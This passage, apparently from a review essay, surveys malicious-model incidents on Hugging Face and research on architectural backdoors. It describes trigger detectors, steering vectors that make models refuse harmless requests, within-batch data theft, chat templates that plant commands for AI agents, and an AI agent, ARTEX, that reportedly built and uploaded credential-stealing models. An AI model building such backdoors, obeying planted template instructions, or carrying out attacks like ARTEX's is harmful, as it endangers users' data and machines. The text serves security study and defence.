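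These discussions cannot show how common such misunderstandings are, because Siddiq and colleagues found the discussions by searching for the names of the consent settings, and people who use a setting without difficulty seldom write about it.

### Copied architectures

*QTrojan*'s claim is about people who take an architecture and train it themselves, but these measurements largely miss them. Nguyen and colleagues searched for the names of models on Hugging Face. Someone who copies a network's code from a GitHub project and trains new weights has no reason to mention such a name. PeaTMOSS, a dataset that Jones and colleagues used, links 28,575 GitHub projects to the pretrained models they depended on in October 2023, so it also does not cover projects that took only an architecture.

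Indirect evidence suggests that most model developers do not design their own architectures. According to Siddiq and colleagues, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about two million Hugging Face models, found more than 4,000 distinct architectures. That is an average of nearly 500 models per architecture, so the great majority of models almost certainly use one that already existed. Many developers probably took the architecture from Transformers, the most common library on the hub, and kept the trained weights as well. If the count relies on the architecture name that each model declares, it would not distinguish the original from a maliciously altered copy with the same name.

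Researchers could count copied architectures more directly by comparing the custom code files on Hugging Face, which are public. The comparison could also show whether the copies differ in ways that affect the model's calculations. Searching GitHub for the command that builds a Transformers model with random weights would find some of the people who retrain from scratch.

Neither method would show whether those people could have designed the architecture themselves. GitHub accounts do not record expertise, and some of the developers in these studies are clearly specialists, such as those at John Snow Labs, whose language-processing library Spark NLP refers to distilbert-student. Many non-experts, such as biologists who train a network through a graphical program, may never publish any code.

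## Incident reports of malicious models

Studies of public code found many programs that could load a harmful file, but no actual attacks. Evidence of real attacks comes mainly from security companies, which search hubs for malicious uploads and publish what they find. A good incident report can show that someone released a malicious model and how it worked, but rarely how many people it harmed. These reports also cover only the attacks that someone noticed.

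In most published cases, the attacker disguised an ordinary malicious program as a model. Some of the repositories contained no model at all.

### Early cases

In early 2024, the security company JFrog reported about 100 models on Hugging Face that did something hidden and unwanted when loaded. Most appeared to be harmless demonstrations by researchers or curious users, but JFrog called 10 "truly malicious", according to *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (2024). *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that around 20% of the flagged models opened a connection that could let someone control the computer remotely. Many seemed to come from a South Korean research network, which suggests security researchers had made them.

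Another security company, ReversingLabs, found two more models with malicious pickle files. According to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025), the models had been online for more than eight months and Hugging Face's scanner had missed them. The researcher who found them thought they looked like tests of a new method, because they did not imitate a popular model. Loading one would still have given an outsider access to the user's computer.

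Attackers have also used malicious models outside hubs. JFrog's *Malicious AI Models Hit PyPI* describes two packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python software, whose names imitated Alibaba's cloud platform. The packages loaded a model file that collected information about the computer and sent it to the attacker. Hugging Face's scans could not have detected the file because it never passed through Hugging Face.

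*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) described, on 30 March 2026, a repository that was labelled as Qwen2, an open language model from Alibaba, but held only a small malicious pickle file. The file had 108 downloads in three days, and none of Hugging Face's scanners had raised a warning.

### The fake OpenAI Privacy Filter

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. On 7 May, the security company HiddenLayer found an imitation on Hugging Face under the account name Open-OSS. The attacker had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's documentation (HiddenLayer, *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"*, 2026).

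The page differed from the original mainly in telling users to download the repository and run a script. The script displayed fake training messages while it fetched a program that stole saved passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The theft worked only on Windows. Users didn't have to turn on `trust_remote_code`, because they started the script themselves.

The attack relied on people trusting the model's name and its popularity, which the attacker had probably faked. The imitation reached first place on the hub's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns typical of automatically generated accounts.

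Hugging Face removed the fake OpenAI repository after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer published no estimate of the number of victims, but Fadilpašić wrote in *A fake OpenAI repository has taken top spot on Hugging Face* that the malware had reached more than 240,000 computers. That figure treats every download as an infected machine, even though the download count was inflated.

HiddenLayer also found six repositories with nearly identical malicious scripts, which another account had uploaded on 24 April. The repositories were named like versions of well-known models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. One of the attacker's servers had also hosted a program connected to an earlier campaign on npm, the JavaScript registry. According to The Hacker News (2026), researchers attribute the malware in that campaign to a Chinese group called Silver Fox. HiddenLayer says only that the two campaigns may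 be linked.

### The imitation Qwen2 models

In October 2026, Pluto Security, which had earlier disclosed the configuration flaw in Transformers, reported a campaign that used small imitation Qwen2 models. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) describes Pluto's findings in Russian. Pluto counted 31 malicious repositories, posted from seven accounts starting in September. The likely targets were people running models on GPU servers, which are valuable for mining cryptocurrency.

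One attack was disguised as a tiny version of Qwen2 for testing. If the victim allowed remote code, the attacker's program ran before any model loaded. The most popular repository contained no model, only a script that installed mining software and disguised it as part of the operating system. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access. The victim's mistake was to allow code from an unknown author, perhaps without realising what the setting permitted.

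Antipov reports that the hub's scanners, from JFrog and Protect AI, looked for known malware and dangerous file formats but missed what the Python code did. Pluto discovered the first wave through backup files that the attacker had accidentally left in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope then removed the linked accounts, but another 19 repositories appeared within days.

The most popular imitation had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, out of more than 32,000 for the whole campaign. Pluto warns that the download count is not the number of infected servers. The gap could be large, since automated tests inflate the counts of small models. Still, this case has better evidence of real harm than the others. Pluto estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000 in cryptocurrency. It also saw nine machines, probably in one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop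 about six minutes later, possibly because an administrator intervened.

The $5,000 covers only the attacker's earnings. Victims paid for the computing power and had to clean their servers, and Pluto warned that removing the mining software might leave a backdoor in place.

### Models built by an AI agent

On 24 November 2026, a new account published a model called "llama-3.2-1b-tuned", apparently a tuned version of a small language model from Meta. Its files contained a credential-stealing program instead of weights. JFrog found it, and ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's report.

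The program could start through custom Python code, pickle files or the chat template. Current default settings in PyTorch and Transformers block the pickle and template routes, but a user who allowed remote code would still have run the program. It collected passwords and access keys from the server and uploaded them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face, so the traffic would have gone to a site many AI developers use every day.

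The program first ran fourteen seconds after the upload, on the computer that had built it. The stolen data included the attacker's own keys and a list of tasks. From these, JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent called ARTEX, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had built, uploaded and tested the model. JFrog could not identify the person directing the agent. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a second model with no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it.

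Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. According to ThreatRoundup, only two were disguised as models. Nine were tests of how software loads a tokenizer, and the other two were for storing stolen data. JFrog found no data from a real victim, so this was an attempted attack with no known damage. The attempt suggests that producing a new disguise now takes very little human work.

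### Malspark's scan

Two days later, a security researcher named Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face as part of a project named Malspark. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports five malicious models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads by 27 November. All five were GGUF files advertised as "uncensored" models, which refuse fewer requests.

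An account called Mir2k published two of them, which had 1,946 of the downloads. Each file had a Windows program hidden after the weights, where the software that runs models does not read it. The models worked normally at first. On 26 November, Mir2k replaced their chat templates so that the models would begin every answer with a command. A user who copied and ran the command would start the hidden program, which could steal passwords, record keystrokes and watch through the webcam.

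Anyone who inspected the template before 26 November would have found nothing wrong with it. Users who kept an early copy were also unaffected, because only new downloads included the changed template. Accounts disagree on when the models went online. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) says that Mir2k created its repositories on 22 November. Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026) dates the two uploads to 22 and 24 November, while HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告* gives 14 and 16 November.

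The other account, timdedid, published three identical models aimed at people who let an AI agent run commands on their computer. When a user's message contained the words "What is", the template added a false instruction for the agent to download and run a script. Fogel and colleagues had demonstrated this kind of template attack in experiments earlier that year. Düzgün could not recover the final script, so its purpose is unclear.

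ThreatRoundup points out that loading any of the five models was harmless unless a person or an agent then ran a command. The title of Düzgün's report refers to more than 2,400 victims, but its text explains that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. The number of victims could be far smaller, or even zero. The download count had reached 2,807 by the time Hugging Face had removed all five models on 29 November, according to 黃 in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬｜Hugging Face現5款毒模型 教你3招自保*. Faisal reported that a copy was still available on Ollama, another service for downloading models.

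### What the attackers exploited

In the four 2026 campaigns described above, the attackers published under accounts they controlled and tried to make the uploads look familiar or desirable. None altered an established model. Most of the attacks would have failed if the user had checked the account name or refused to run the supplier's code. Users need some knowledge of programming to judge a script, but they can check an account name without any expertise, and knowing how to design a neural network would have helped very little.

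Retraining from scratch would not have helped either, because none of the attacks was stored in the weights. The cases also provide little information about the user in *QTrojan*, whose computer is not the target.

Unit 42, a research team at Palo Alto Networks, showed that someone could register an abandoned account name and recreate a model's old address. Programs that fetch the model by name would then receive the new owner's files. The team did this as a test and reported the problem to Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face.

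A break-in at the hub could be worse, because an attacker might change models that people already had good reason to trust. Attackers entered part of Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company found no evidence that anyone tampered with public models. Elastic Security Labs' *Hugging Face breach*, which draws on the fuller timeline Hugging Face published later in July, reports the same.

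### How common malicious models are

Malspark's scan gives the closest thing to a base rate for malicious models, at five in 3,273,389, or about one in 655,000. Protect AI's scanner flagged far more models. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, says the scanner had checked 1.41 million Hugging Face repositories and reported unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models.

| What was counted | Number | Out of | Rate |
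|---|---|---|---|
| Models that Düzgün judged malicious | 5 | 3,273,389 model repositories | 1 in 655,000 |
| The same models, among GGUF repositories only | 5 | 226,310 repositories | 1 in 45,000 |
| Models that Protect AI's scanner flagged | 51,700 | 1.41 million repositories | 1 in 27 |

Protect AI's figure is a count of warnings, and most of the flagged models may be harmless. But Malspark's figure is probably too low. Its published findings concern chat templates and data added to the end of GGUF files, so the scan may well have missed malicious Python code like that in the Qwen2 imitations.

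The scan also covered only one day, and Hugging Face had already removed many of the 51 repositories in the other three campaigns. Another wave came a few days later, when JFrog found at least 3,501 Spaces and 201 model repositories that directed people to malware disguised as computer game cheats. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* dates most of the activity to 29 and 30 November. Some of the model repositories were empty, so whether they count as malicious models depends on the definition.

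A particular user's risk also differs from the base rate. Someone who downloads a popular model from its maker's verified account is probably much safer than the average suggests. These attackers target people who search for uncensored versions or newly released models. Mir2k had also created 12 empty repositories named after models that people expected companies to release.

Careful attackers are also harder to find. The Privacy Filter imitation drew attention by reaching the top of a public list, and the Qwen2 attacker left files behind. An attacker who avoided both mistakes and targeted one company might never appear in a report. The two models that ReversingLabs found were online for months before anyone noticed them, even though they weren't convincingly disguised.

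Most of the companies that report these cases sell security products, so they benefit when people worry about malicious models. Düzgün's report also promotes a scanner, though a free and open-source one. These interests are a reason to be careful with headlines and download counts, but a weaker reason to doubt that the attacks happened. The finders published technical details that others can check, and Hugging Face removed the main repositories. Commercial interest may also affect which failures become public. For example, Pluto reported what the JFrog and Protect AI scanners had missed.

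### Backdoors in the wild

The chat template in the timdedid models contained a backdoor with a trigger phrase. None of these incident reports confirms that an attacker released an architectural or weight backdoor to real users.

*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* claims that "real-world evidence now exists" for architectural backdoors, based on the 51,700 models that Protect AI's scanner flagged, including a popular model called SoccerTwos. That total appears to cover every kind of threat the scanner flags, so it cannot be read as a count of suspected architectural backdoors. The survey also treats the scanner's flag on SoccerTwos as evidence without showing that anyone found a trigger or a harmful output.

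Protect AI's database, which Palo Alto Networks now runs, lists other models with the same kind of flag, including one in a repository belonging to the chip company NVIDIA. Palo Alto Networks' entry for *nvidia / GEAR-SONIC*, from a scan on 27 July 2026, describes the threat as "ONNX Model Contains Architectural Backdoor" but gives the result only as "Suspicious". NVIDIA would be a surprising source of a deliberate backdoor, though an outsider or an employee could in principle have inserted one.

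The flag also appears on small practice models trained to play simple games. Two Palo Alto Networks entries from October 2024, *dyingc / ppo-SnowballTarget* and *crowbarmassage / ppo-Pyramids*, are for models from different accounts. It is hard to see what an attacker would gain from either. The models may share a harmless design feature that the scanner wrongly flags as a backdoor, but someone would have to examine the graphs to confirm this.

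Such mistakes are plausible given what the scanner looks for. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT TF 200* says an architectural backdoor in a TensorFlow model is typically a parallel path from the model's input to its output. Many legitimate networks also have parallel paths, so finding one does not show what it does or why someone put it there. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT ONNX 200* advises users to look at a diagram of the suspect graph or, if they can't, to contact the model's creator. A non-expert would struggle to interpret the diagram, and a malicious creator would have no reason to answer honestly.

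Files with architectural backdoors exist on Hugging Face. One is zm1990s's *Insecure-Model-Examples / backdoor.onnx*, in a repository that openly describes its contents as insecure examples. *ONNX-BACKDOOR*, an entry in JFrog's catalogue of threats, explains how an attacker could build such a file but does not report an actual case.

The lack of confirmed cases has two plausible explanations. Backdoors may be rare, because attackers who want passwords or computing power can get them immediately by running code, whereas a backdoor in a model is useful only if someone deploys the model and the attacker can exploit its mistakes. Backdoors may also be present but unnoticed, because a hidden path made of ordinary operations contacts no suspicious server and installs no program. A victim would see only an occasional wrong answer, which any model can produce.

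Researchers could test part of this by examining the graphs that scanners have already flagged and publishing what each suspicious path does. Even a few dozen would give a first estimate of how often scanners flag graphs correctly. Backdoored weights would be harder to study this way because no comparable public list of suspected cases exists.

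## Experiments with backdoored architectures

Several research groups have built architectural backdoors, though no incident report confirms that an attacker has released one to real users. These groups test whether training a downloaded model on one's own data removes the backdoor.

Training runs a network on examples, measures its errors and adjusts the weights to reduce them. It changes only the numbers that the architecture marks as learnable. An operation such as "take the smallest of these nine values" has no learnable numbers, so it works the same way after training as before. Training also corrects only the errors that occur. A user's own photographs will almost never contain the attacker's trigger, so a backdoor that is inactive without it causes no errors for training to correct.

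A backdoor that fires by accident on ordinary images is much less likely to survive training, because it causes errors and the weights can adjust to cancel it out. Bober-Irizar and colleagues saw this happen with some of their designs, and suggest that the weights can learn a copy of the backdoor's signal and subtract it.

### How the first architectural backdoor worked

Bober-Irizar and colleagues explain their 2022 backdoor design using AlexNet, an older image classifier. Its early layers pick out features such as shapes and textures, and its late layers turn those features into an answer. The researchers put the backdoor in the pooling layer in between, which shrinks the features to a fixed size by averaging them.

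The backdoored architecture has an extra connection that carries the raw image straight to the pooling layer. The attacker needs this shortcut because the user's training will set the weights of the early layers, and a fixed detector can't recognize the trigger after the image has passed through several layers with unknown weights. The detector therefore works on the original image, and the pooling layer adds the detector's output to the normal features. Ideally, this output is zero when the trigger is absent. When the trigger is present, the output is large enough to overwhelm the features and make the late layers give a wrong answer.

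The trigger in the first version was a block of white pixels, three wide and three high. The detector applies the formula (e^x − 1)^10 to each pixel, where x is its brightness:

| Pixel | x | e^x − 1 | (e^x − 1)^10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −1 | −0.63 | 0.01 |
| Mid-grey | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Light grey | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| White | 1 | 1.72 | 224 |

Taking the tenth power makes white pixels stand out from almost everything else. The detector then replaces each value with the smallest value in the 3×3 square around it, so a lone white pixel loses its high score, while the centre of a solid white block keeps its score of 224. For colour images, the detector keeps the highest of the red, green and blue values. None of these steps has learnable parameters.

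White patches also appear in ordinary photographs, so this version fired by accident. The researchers changed the trigger to a 3×3 checkerboard of black and white pixels. The new detector runs the calculation on the image and again on its negative, in which black and white are swapped. It averages each set of results over a 3×3 square and multiplies the two averages, so the score is high only if the square contains both black and white.

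If the detector took the tenth power before averaging, with the same constants, a checkerboard of five white and four black pixels would score about 12,400 and a solid white block about 2.3. However, averaging ignores how the pixels are arranged, so a sharp edge with six white pixels beside three black ones would score about 11,200. Few photographs have edges that extreme, but scanned text might.

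### Direct use, fine-tuning and retraining

For their main tests, Bober-Irizar and colleagues put the checkerboard detector into VGG-11, another image classifier, and compared it with two weight backdoors. In BadNets, the attacker adds examples containing the trigger to the training data. In the Handcrafted attack, the attacker edits a trained model's weights directly.

They tested direct use on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes:

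| Model | Clean accuracy | Triggered accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 81.4% | 77.8% |
| BadNets | 81.2% | 10.1% |
| Handcrafted | 77.0% | 19.6% |
| Architectural backdoor | 80.2% | 10.0% |

With ten classes, 10% accuracy is no better than guessing. The architectural backdoor did as much damage as BadNets and lowered clean accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points, which a user would be unlikely to notice without a clean copy for comparison. For each attack, the researchers trained 50 models and reported the one with the highest ratio of clean to triggered accuracy among those with at least 75% clean accuracy. This selection is fair for models that are used directly, since a real attacker could also train many and publish the best one, but it does not show how well the attack works in a typical run.

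In the fine-tuning test, the attacker publishes a classifier for German road signs and the user adapts it to Belgian ones. The German dataset had 19,829 images and the Belgian one had 3,158. The Handcrafted backdoor disappeared after one pass through the new data and the BadNets backdoor faded gradually, but the architectural backdoor remained. Its accuracy on images with the trigger changed from time to time because the network gave them all the same label, and that label changed.

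To test retraining from scratch, the researchers trained the network on a new task, recognising 12 celebrities. As expected, this removed both weight backdoors, and the trigger affected those models no more than a network that had never had a backdoor. With the architectural backdoor, the trigger still reduced accuracy to chance level, about an eighth of the accuracy without it. In one example, the network identified everyone in the photographs containing the trigger as Will Smith. This time the researchers trained each model 50 times to measure the variation between runs, so the result does not depend on picking the best run. The architectural backdoor also survived retraining on CIFAR-10 and on the German road signs.

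The experiments used small networks and images no larger than 48×48 pixels. The attack was untargeted, so the attacker could not have chosen Will Smith as the answer. The detector's signal disturbs the features, but the user's newly trained weights determine which answer comes out. To choose the answer, an attacker would need a design that treats the possible answers differently or responds to several triggers. An untargeted attack could still be enough for someone who only wants to stop a camera from recognising them.

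The backdoor's extra connection is another weakness because it is visible in a diagram of the network. Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest that users could reject any architecture with a direct path from the input to the output, though this would also rule out some harmless designs.

### Detectors for any trigger

In *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) set out to fix the faults in the earlier design, which four of them had helped create. They report that the original backdoor activated only some of the time, that training could disable it and that it slightly reduced accuracy. They blame its detector, which gave weak signals even on images without the trigger. A network trained with the detector in place adapted to these signals, but adding the detector to a finished network would have damaged its accuracy.

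Langford and colleagues' new detector combines standard neural-network operations into approximations of logic gates, the basic units of digital electronics. A chain of these gates can check whether a patch of an image matches a pattern and give a clear yes or no. The attacker can therefore choose any pattern as the trigger, and can insert the backdoor before or after training without affecting normal performance. Langford and colleagues also describe 12 types of architectural backdoor, which differ in where they detect the trigger, how the signal travels and how it rejoins the network.

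They also claim that their backdoors provably survive retraining. The detector has no learnable parameters, so its output will be the same whatever data the user trains on. The backdoor's effect after retraining may still depend on where the detector's signal rejoins the network. If the signal overrides the final output, the user's weights cannot affect it, but if it joins earlier, it still passes through layers the user has trained.

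One example is a camera that reads number plates on a private road. A driver who wants to avoid detection uploads a backdoored model to a hub, and the road's operator downloads and fine-tunes it. A sticker beside the plate then makes the system report the wrong number.

An attacker who can run code on the operator's computer would not need a backdoored architecture. Langford and colleagues therefore assume a careful victim, who trains the model in a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a program can do) and converts it to a format that allows only standard operations. These precautions would stop much of the malware in the incident reports, but not a backdoor made from standard operations.

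### Searching for vulnerable architectures

An attacker might not need to add a detector. In *Neural Architectural Backdoors*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2022) looked for ordinary architectures that are unusually easy to fool. They used neural architecture search, in which software tries many designs and keeps the best. Such searches usually take a lot of computing power, so people may prefer to download a design someone else has found.

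The triggers come from a separate neural network called a generator. It adds a different disturbance to each image to push the classifier towards an answer the attacker has chosen. The attacker keeps the generator and publishes only the architecture.

The search covered 15,625 designs, each with six connections that could use any of five operations. Training a classifier and a generator for every design would have taken too long, so Pang and colleagues scored the designs without training. They attached an untrained generator to a classifier with random weights and calculated the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that describes how the output responds to small changes in the generator's weights. The score is the matrix's condition number, κ = λ_max / λ_min, where λ_max and λ_min are its largest and smallest eigenvalues. A low score suggests that the generator will be easy to train.

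Among 900 randomly chosen designs, those with lower scores had much higher attack success, but scores had little correlation with clean accuracy. An attacker could therefore search for a vulnerable design without losing much clean accuracy. The search algorithm started with a pool of random designs. It repeatedly drew a small sample from the pool, changed one operation in the best design in that sample, and replaced the oldest design in the pool with the result.

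Pang and colleagues compared the design they found with ResNet18, a widely used classifier, and two random designs. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10:

| Architecture | Direct use | After fine-tuning | After retraining from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious search | 81.5% | 74.4% | 64.6% |
| ResNet18 | 59.7% | 53.9% | 31.2% |
| Random design I | 53.2% | 45.8% | 39.7% |
| Random design II | 47.0% | 45.2% | 45.0% |

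The attack also worked fairly well on architectures that nobody had tampered with. Much of its success therefore comes from a general weakness of neural networks, which is that carefully chosen disturbances can often fool them. The malicious search accounts only for the difference in success between the architecture it produced and the untampered ones. After retraining, the difference from ResNet18 was 33 percentage points on CIFAR-10 but only five on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

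In these experiments, retraining meant training again from new random weights on the same dataset. Bober-Irizar and colleagues also tested their backdoor under harder conditions by switching from images of everyday objects to images of faces. Pang and colleagues trained a new generator for each dataset, so a real attacker would probably need data similar to the user's.

The malicious design has no extra connection to detect, but its vulnerability may be easy to disrupt. Pang and colleagues tried all 32 ways of assigning two filter sizes to five of its connections, and attack success ranged from 48% to 87%. They suspected that certain combinations create shortcuts for recognising the trigger, but did not confirm this.

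Bober-Irizar and colleagues had tried their own search with a fixed trigger and a different algorithm, but it largely failed. The effect on the network's answers was too small to matter, and fine-tuning removed it within a few passes through the data. Pang and colleagues may have done better because their generator could tailor the trigger to each image.

### Leaks between users

Later researchers applied architectural backdoors to language models, where they can harm people other than the one who sends the trigger. To save computing power, a server often groups requests from several users into a batch and processes them together. Each user's answer should depend only on that user's request. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) showed that a malicious architecture can make an answer depend on other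 users' requests in the same batch.

The attacker sends a request that starts with a secret phrase. The backdoor adds up some of the numbers the model's first layer computes for the start of the request and compares the total with a stored constant. If they match, the backdoor copies data from one position in the batch to another. In the "get" attack, the attacker receives the victim's answer. In the "set" attack, the victim receives an answer meant for the attacker. Together, the two attacks added 19 operations to a version of Google's Gemma model that already had more than 4,000.

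Küchler and colleagues did not measure success rates for these attacks, because direct copying always works once the trigger fires. In practice, attackers don't control which users share their batch. The published example also assumes that the attacker is first in the batch and the victim second. An attacker could therefore spy on random users much more easily than on a particular person.

A "steer" attack changes how the model answers the victim. The researchers trained part of the model on 100 examples of the desired behaviour and recorded how the weights changed. The backdoor applies that change only when the trigger is present. They tested the attack on three language models, with seven choices of layer for each. With the best choice, the models repeated the user's question 88% to 100% of the time, compared with 5% to 8% without the attack. This could expose private questions if the attacker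 also copied the answers.

Steering also made all three models refuse every request in the test, while the unmodified models refused at most 29%. Other choices of layer worked much less well. For example, steering made Gemma threaten to report the user in 99% of cases with the best choice and 3% with the worst. An attacker could test every choice of layer before releasing the model.

When someone runs a model alone on a laptop, there are no other users to spy on. The risk is greater for a small company that offers a downloaded model as a public service, because its customers' inputs would share batches with those of strangers.

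### Steering vision-language models

*Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic et al., July 2026) extended architectural backdoors to models that combine text and images. The backdoor detects a word or character in the user's text and then pushes the model's internal calculations towards a behaviour the attacker has chosen.

For each token number z in the text, the detector calculates σ(100 × (0.5 − |z − τ|)), where τ is the number of the trigger token and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. An exact match gives σ(50) ≈ 1, and a number that is off by one gives σ(−50) ≈ 0. The detector takes the highest value in the whole text, so the trigger can appear anywhere.

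To find the right push, the attacker prepares two small sets of prompts. One set might contain requests that the model refuses and the other harmless requests that it answers. At a chosen layer, the model represents each prompt as a long list of numbers. The attacker averages these lists within each set and subtracts one average from the other:

s = λ(μ_A − μ_B)

Here μ_A is the average for the behaviour the attacker wants, μ_B is the average for normal behaviour, and λ sets the strength of the resulting steering vector, s. When the detector fires, the backdoor adds s to the model's calculations at that layer. Otherwise it adds almost nothing, and clean accuracy stayed the same in the question-answering tests.

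| Attacker's goal | Model | Result with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse harmless questions | LLaVA-1.5 | 98.7% and 99.8% on two datasets |
| Refuse harmless questions | Qwen3-VL | 100% on both datasets |
| Call harmful images harmless | LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL | 100% |
| Identify other makes of car as BMWs | LLaVA-1.5 | 99.8% |
| Identify other makes of car as BMWs | Qwen3-VL | 99.1% |
| Add violence to images generated from harmless descriptions | FLUX-1 | 91.4% of images, up from 0.0% |
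| Add violence to images generated from harmless descriptions | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 27.0% of images, up from about 0.1% |

The figures for violence come from one dataset, and another AI model judged whether each image was violent.

The attack did more visible damage in image search. The researchers tried to make the BLIP model return pictures of women for searches that described men. The share of top results showing women rose from 15.2% to 65.1%, but the share of searches that found the right picture fell from 34.8% to 11.7%. An operator who examined these searches would probably notice something was wrong.

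Some of the triggers were common words, including "image" and "car", so a user who asked ordinary questions about pictures could set off the backdoor while testing the model. The image generators had a less obvious trigger, a Cyrillic letter that looks the same as the Latin "o" and would almost never turn up in an English-language test.

On Hugging Face, the backdoor would reach users as custom code, so they would have to turn on `trust_remote_code` to run it. Briglia and colleagues argue that the requirement gives users little warning, because well-known models from companies such as Microsoft also need the setting.

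### Attacks that depend on the supplier's weights

*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* claims that neither fine-tuning nor resetting the weights is enough to remove an architectural backdoor. This claim fits the designs of Bober-Irizar et al. and Langford et al., but it is too broad to cover the newer attacks, which also rely on values computed from the supplier's weights.

| Attack | Needs from the supplier's weights | After retraining from scratch |
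|---|---|---|
| Bober-Irizar and colleagues | Nothing | Worked in tests, including on a new task |
| Langford and colleagues | Nothing | The detector survives by construction |
| Pang and colleagues | Nothing, but the generator must suit the user's model | Worked less well in tests on the same dataset |
| Küchler and colleagues, copying | The constant that identifies the trigger | Untested. The trigger would probably stop working |
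| Küchler and colleagues, steering | The constant and the recorded change in the weights | Untested. Would probably fail |
| Briglia and colleagues | The steering vector | Untested. Would probably fail or become untargeted |

Küchler and colleagues' copying operations use no weights, so they would remain in the architecture after retraining. But the detector checks whether the total of the first layer's numbers is within 0.01 of a constant from the original model. New weights would produce a different total for the secret phrase, so the attacker could no longer activate the backdoor. Fine-tuning might have the same effect if it changes the first layer. A detector that used no weights would still work after retraining, so retraining is not a reliable defence against copying attacks in general.

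The detector in Briglia and colleagues' attack depends only on token numbers, so it would still work after retraining as long as the user kept the same tokenizer and the stored trigger number. The steering vector, however, describes a direction in the original model's internal calculations. A model retrained from random weights would probably represent refusal in a different direction, and two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular. Adding the old vector would then do little to cause refusals.

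The steering vector's effect depended on how the researchers calculated it, even with the original weights. For LLaVA, a vector calculated from text alone caused refusals in 64.8% of cases on one dataset, compared with 98.7% for one calculated from prompts paired with a plain black image. Increasing the better vector's strength from 2 to 3 reduced its success rate to 12.9%. Steering too strongly can damage the model's output, so after retraining, an old vector might still cause errors without producing the behaviour the attacker wanted.

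Many users would lose the vector. The published code stores it in a buffer, which holds numbers that training does not change. The buffer starts as all zeros, and the downloaded weights supply the real values. A model built from the code without those weights would therefore add zero whenever the detector fired. The vector would remain if the user loaded the whole model and then reset only its learnable weights, or if the attacker wrote the numbers directly into the code.

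This also makes it debatable whether the attack is purely architectural. In the 2023 version of their paper, Bober-Irizar and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot fix any weights after sharing the model or decide which numbers are learnable. A buffer of values chosen by the attacker seems to violate that assumption.

Fine-tuning is a more realistic test for these models than training from scratch, because few users could afford to train eight billion weights. Briglia and colleagues report no such test, although they point out that ordinary fine-tuning would leave the detector unchanged. Light fine-tuning would probably leave the steering vector useful too, since it changes the model's internal calculations only slightly. The choice of trigger could matter more. If the trigger is "image" and that word appears throughout the user's training data, the backdoor will keep causing errors and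 the weights may learn to counteract it. This wouldn't happen with a rare Cyrillic letter, because the training data would not activate the backdoor.

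## Experiments with backdoored quantum circuits

Chu and colleagues claim that QTrojan, their architectural backdoor for quantum neural networks, still works after the user trains the circuit. Readers can check this claim by following a single qubit through the circuit, but it is much harder to find out whether anyone downloads and trains circuits this way.

### How a quantum neural network works

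A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit. Its state is a combination α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where α and β are complex numbers and |α|² + |β|² = 1. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|². Multiplying α and β by the same complex number of magnitude 1, called an overall phase, changes neither probability.

A qubit's state can be pictured as a point on a sphere, with |0⟩ at the top and |1⟩ at the bottom. Rotation gates turn the sphere around one of three axes. For example, RX turns it around the x axis and RY around the y axis. QTrojan depends on the fact that a point on the axis of a rotation does not move.

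The encoding layer of a quantum neural network loads the data by a fixed rule, so it has nothing to train. In angle encoding, a common method, an RY gate encodes each input number x in its own qubit as the state cos(x)|0⟩ + sin(x)|1⟩. The trainable block then rotates the qubits by angles that an ordinary computer adjusts during training, and links the qubits with two-qubit gates. Repeated measurements estimate the probabilities that determine the answer.

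Before the circuit can run, a compiler translates it into control pulses using a configuration file that describes the machine's current state. The compiler must repeat this for each new input because the data are part of the circuit.

Chu and colleagues argue that most circuits designed by automated search are too complicated for people to inspect. Even randomly wired gates can be competitive on standard tests, so a strange arrangement is not a sign of tampering. However, Chu and colleagues used a regular, hand-designed circuit in their experiments, and QTrojan's gates surround the encoding layer, where an expert might notice them more easily than in the middle of an automatically designed block.

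### QTrojan on one qubit

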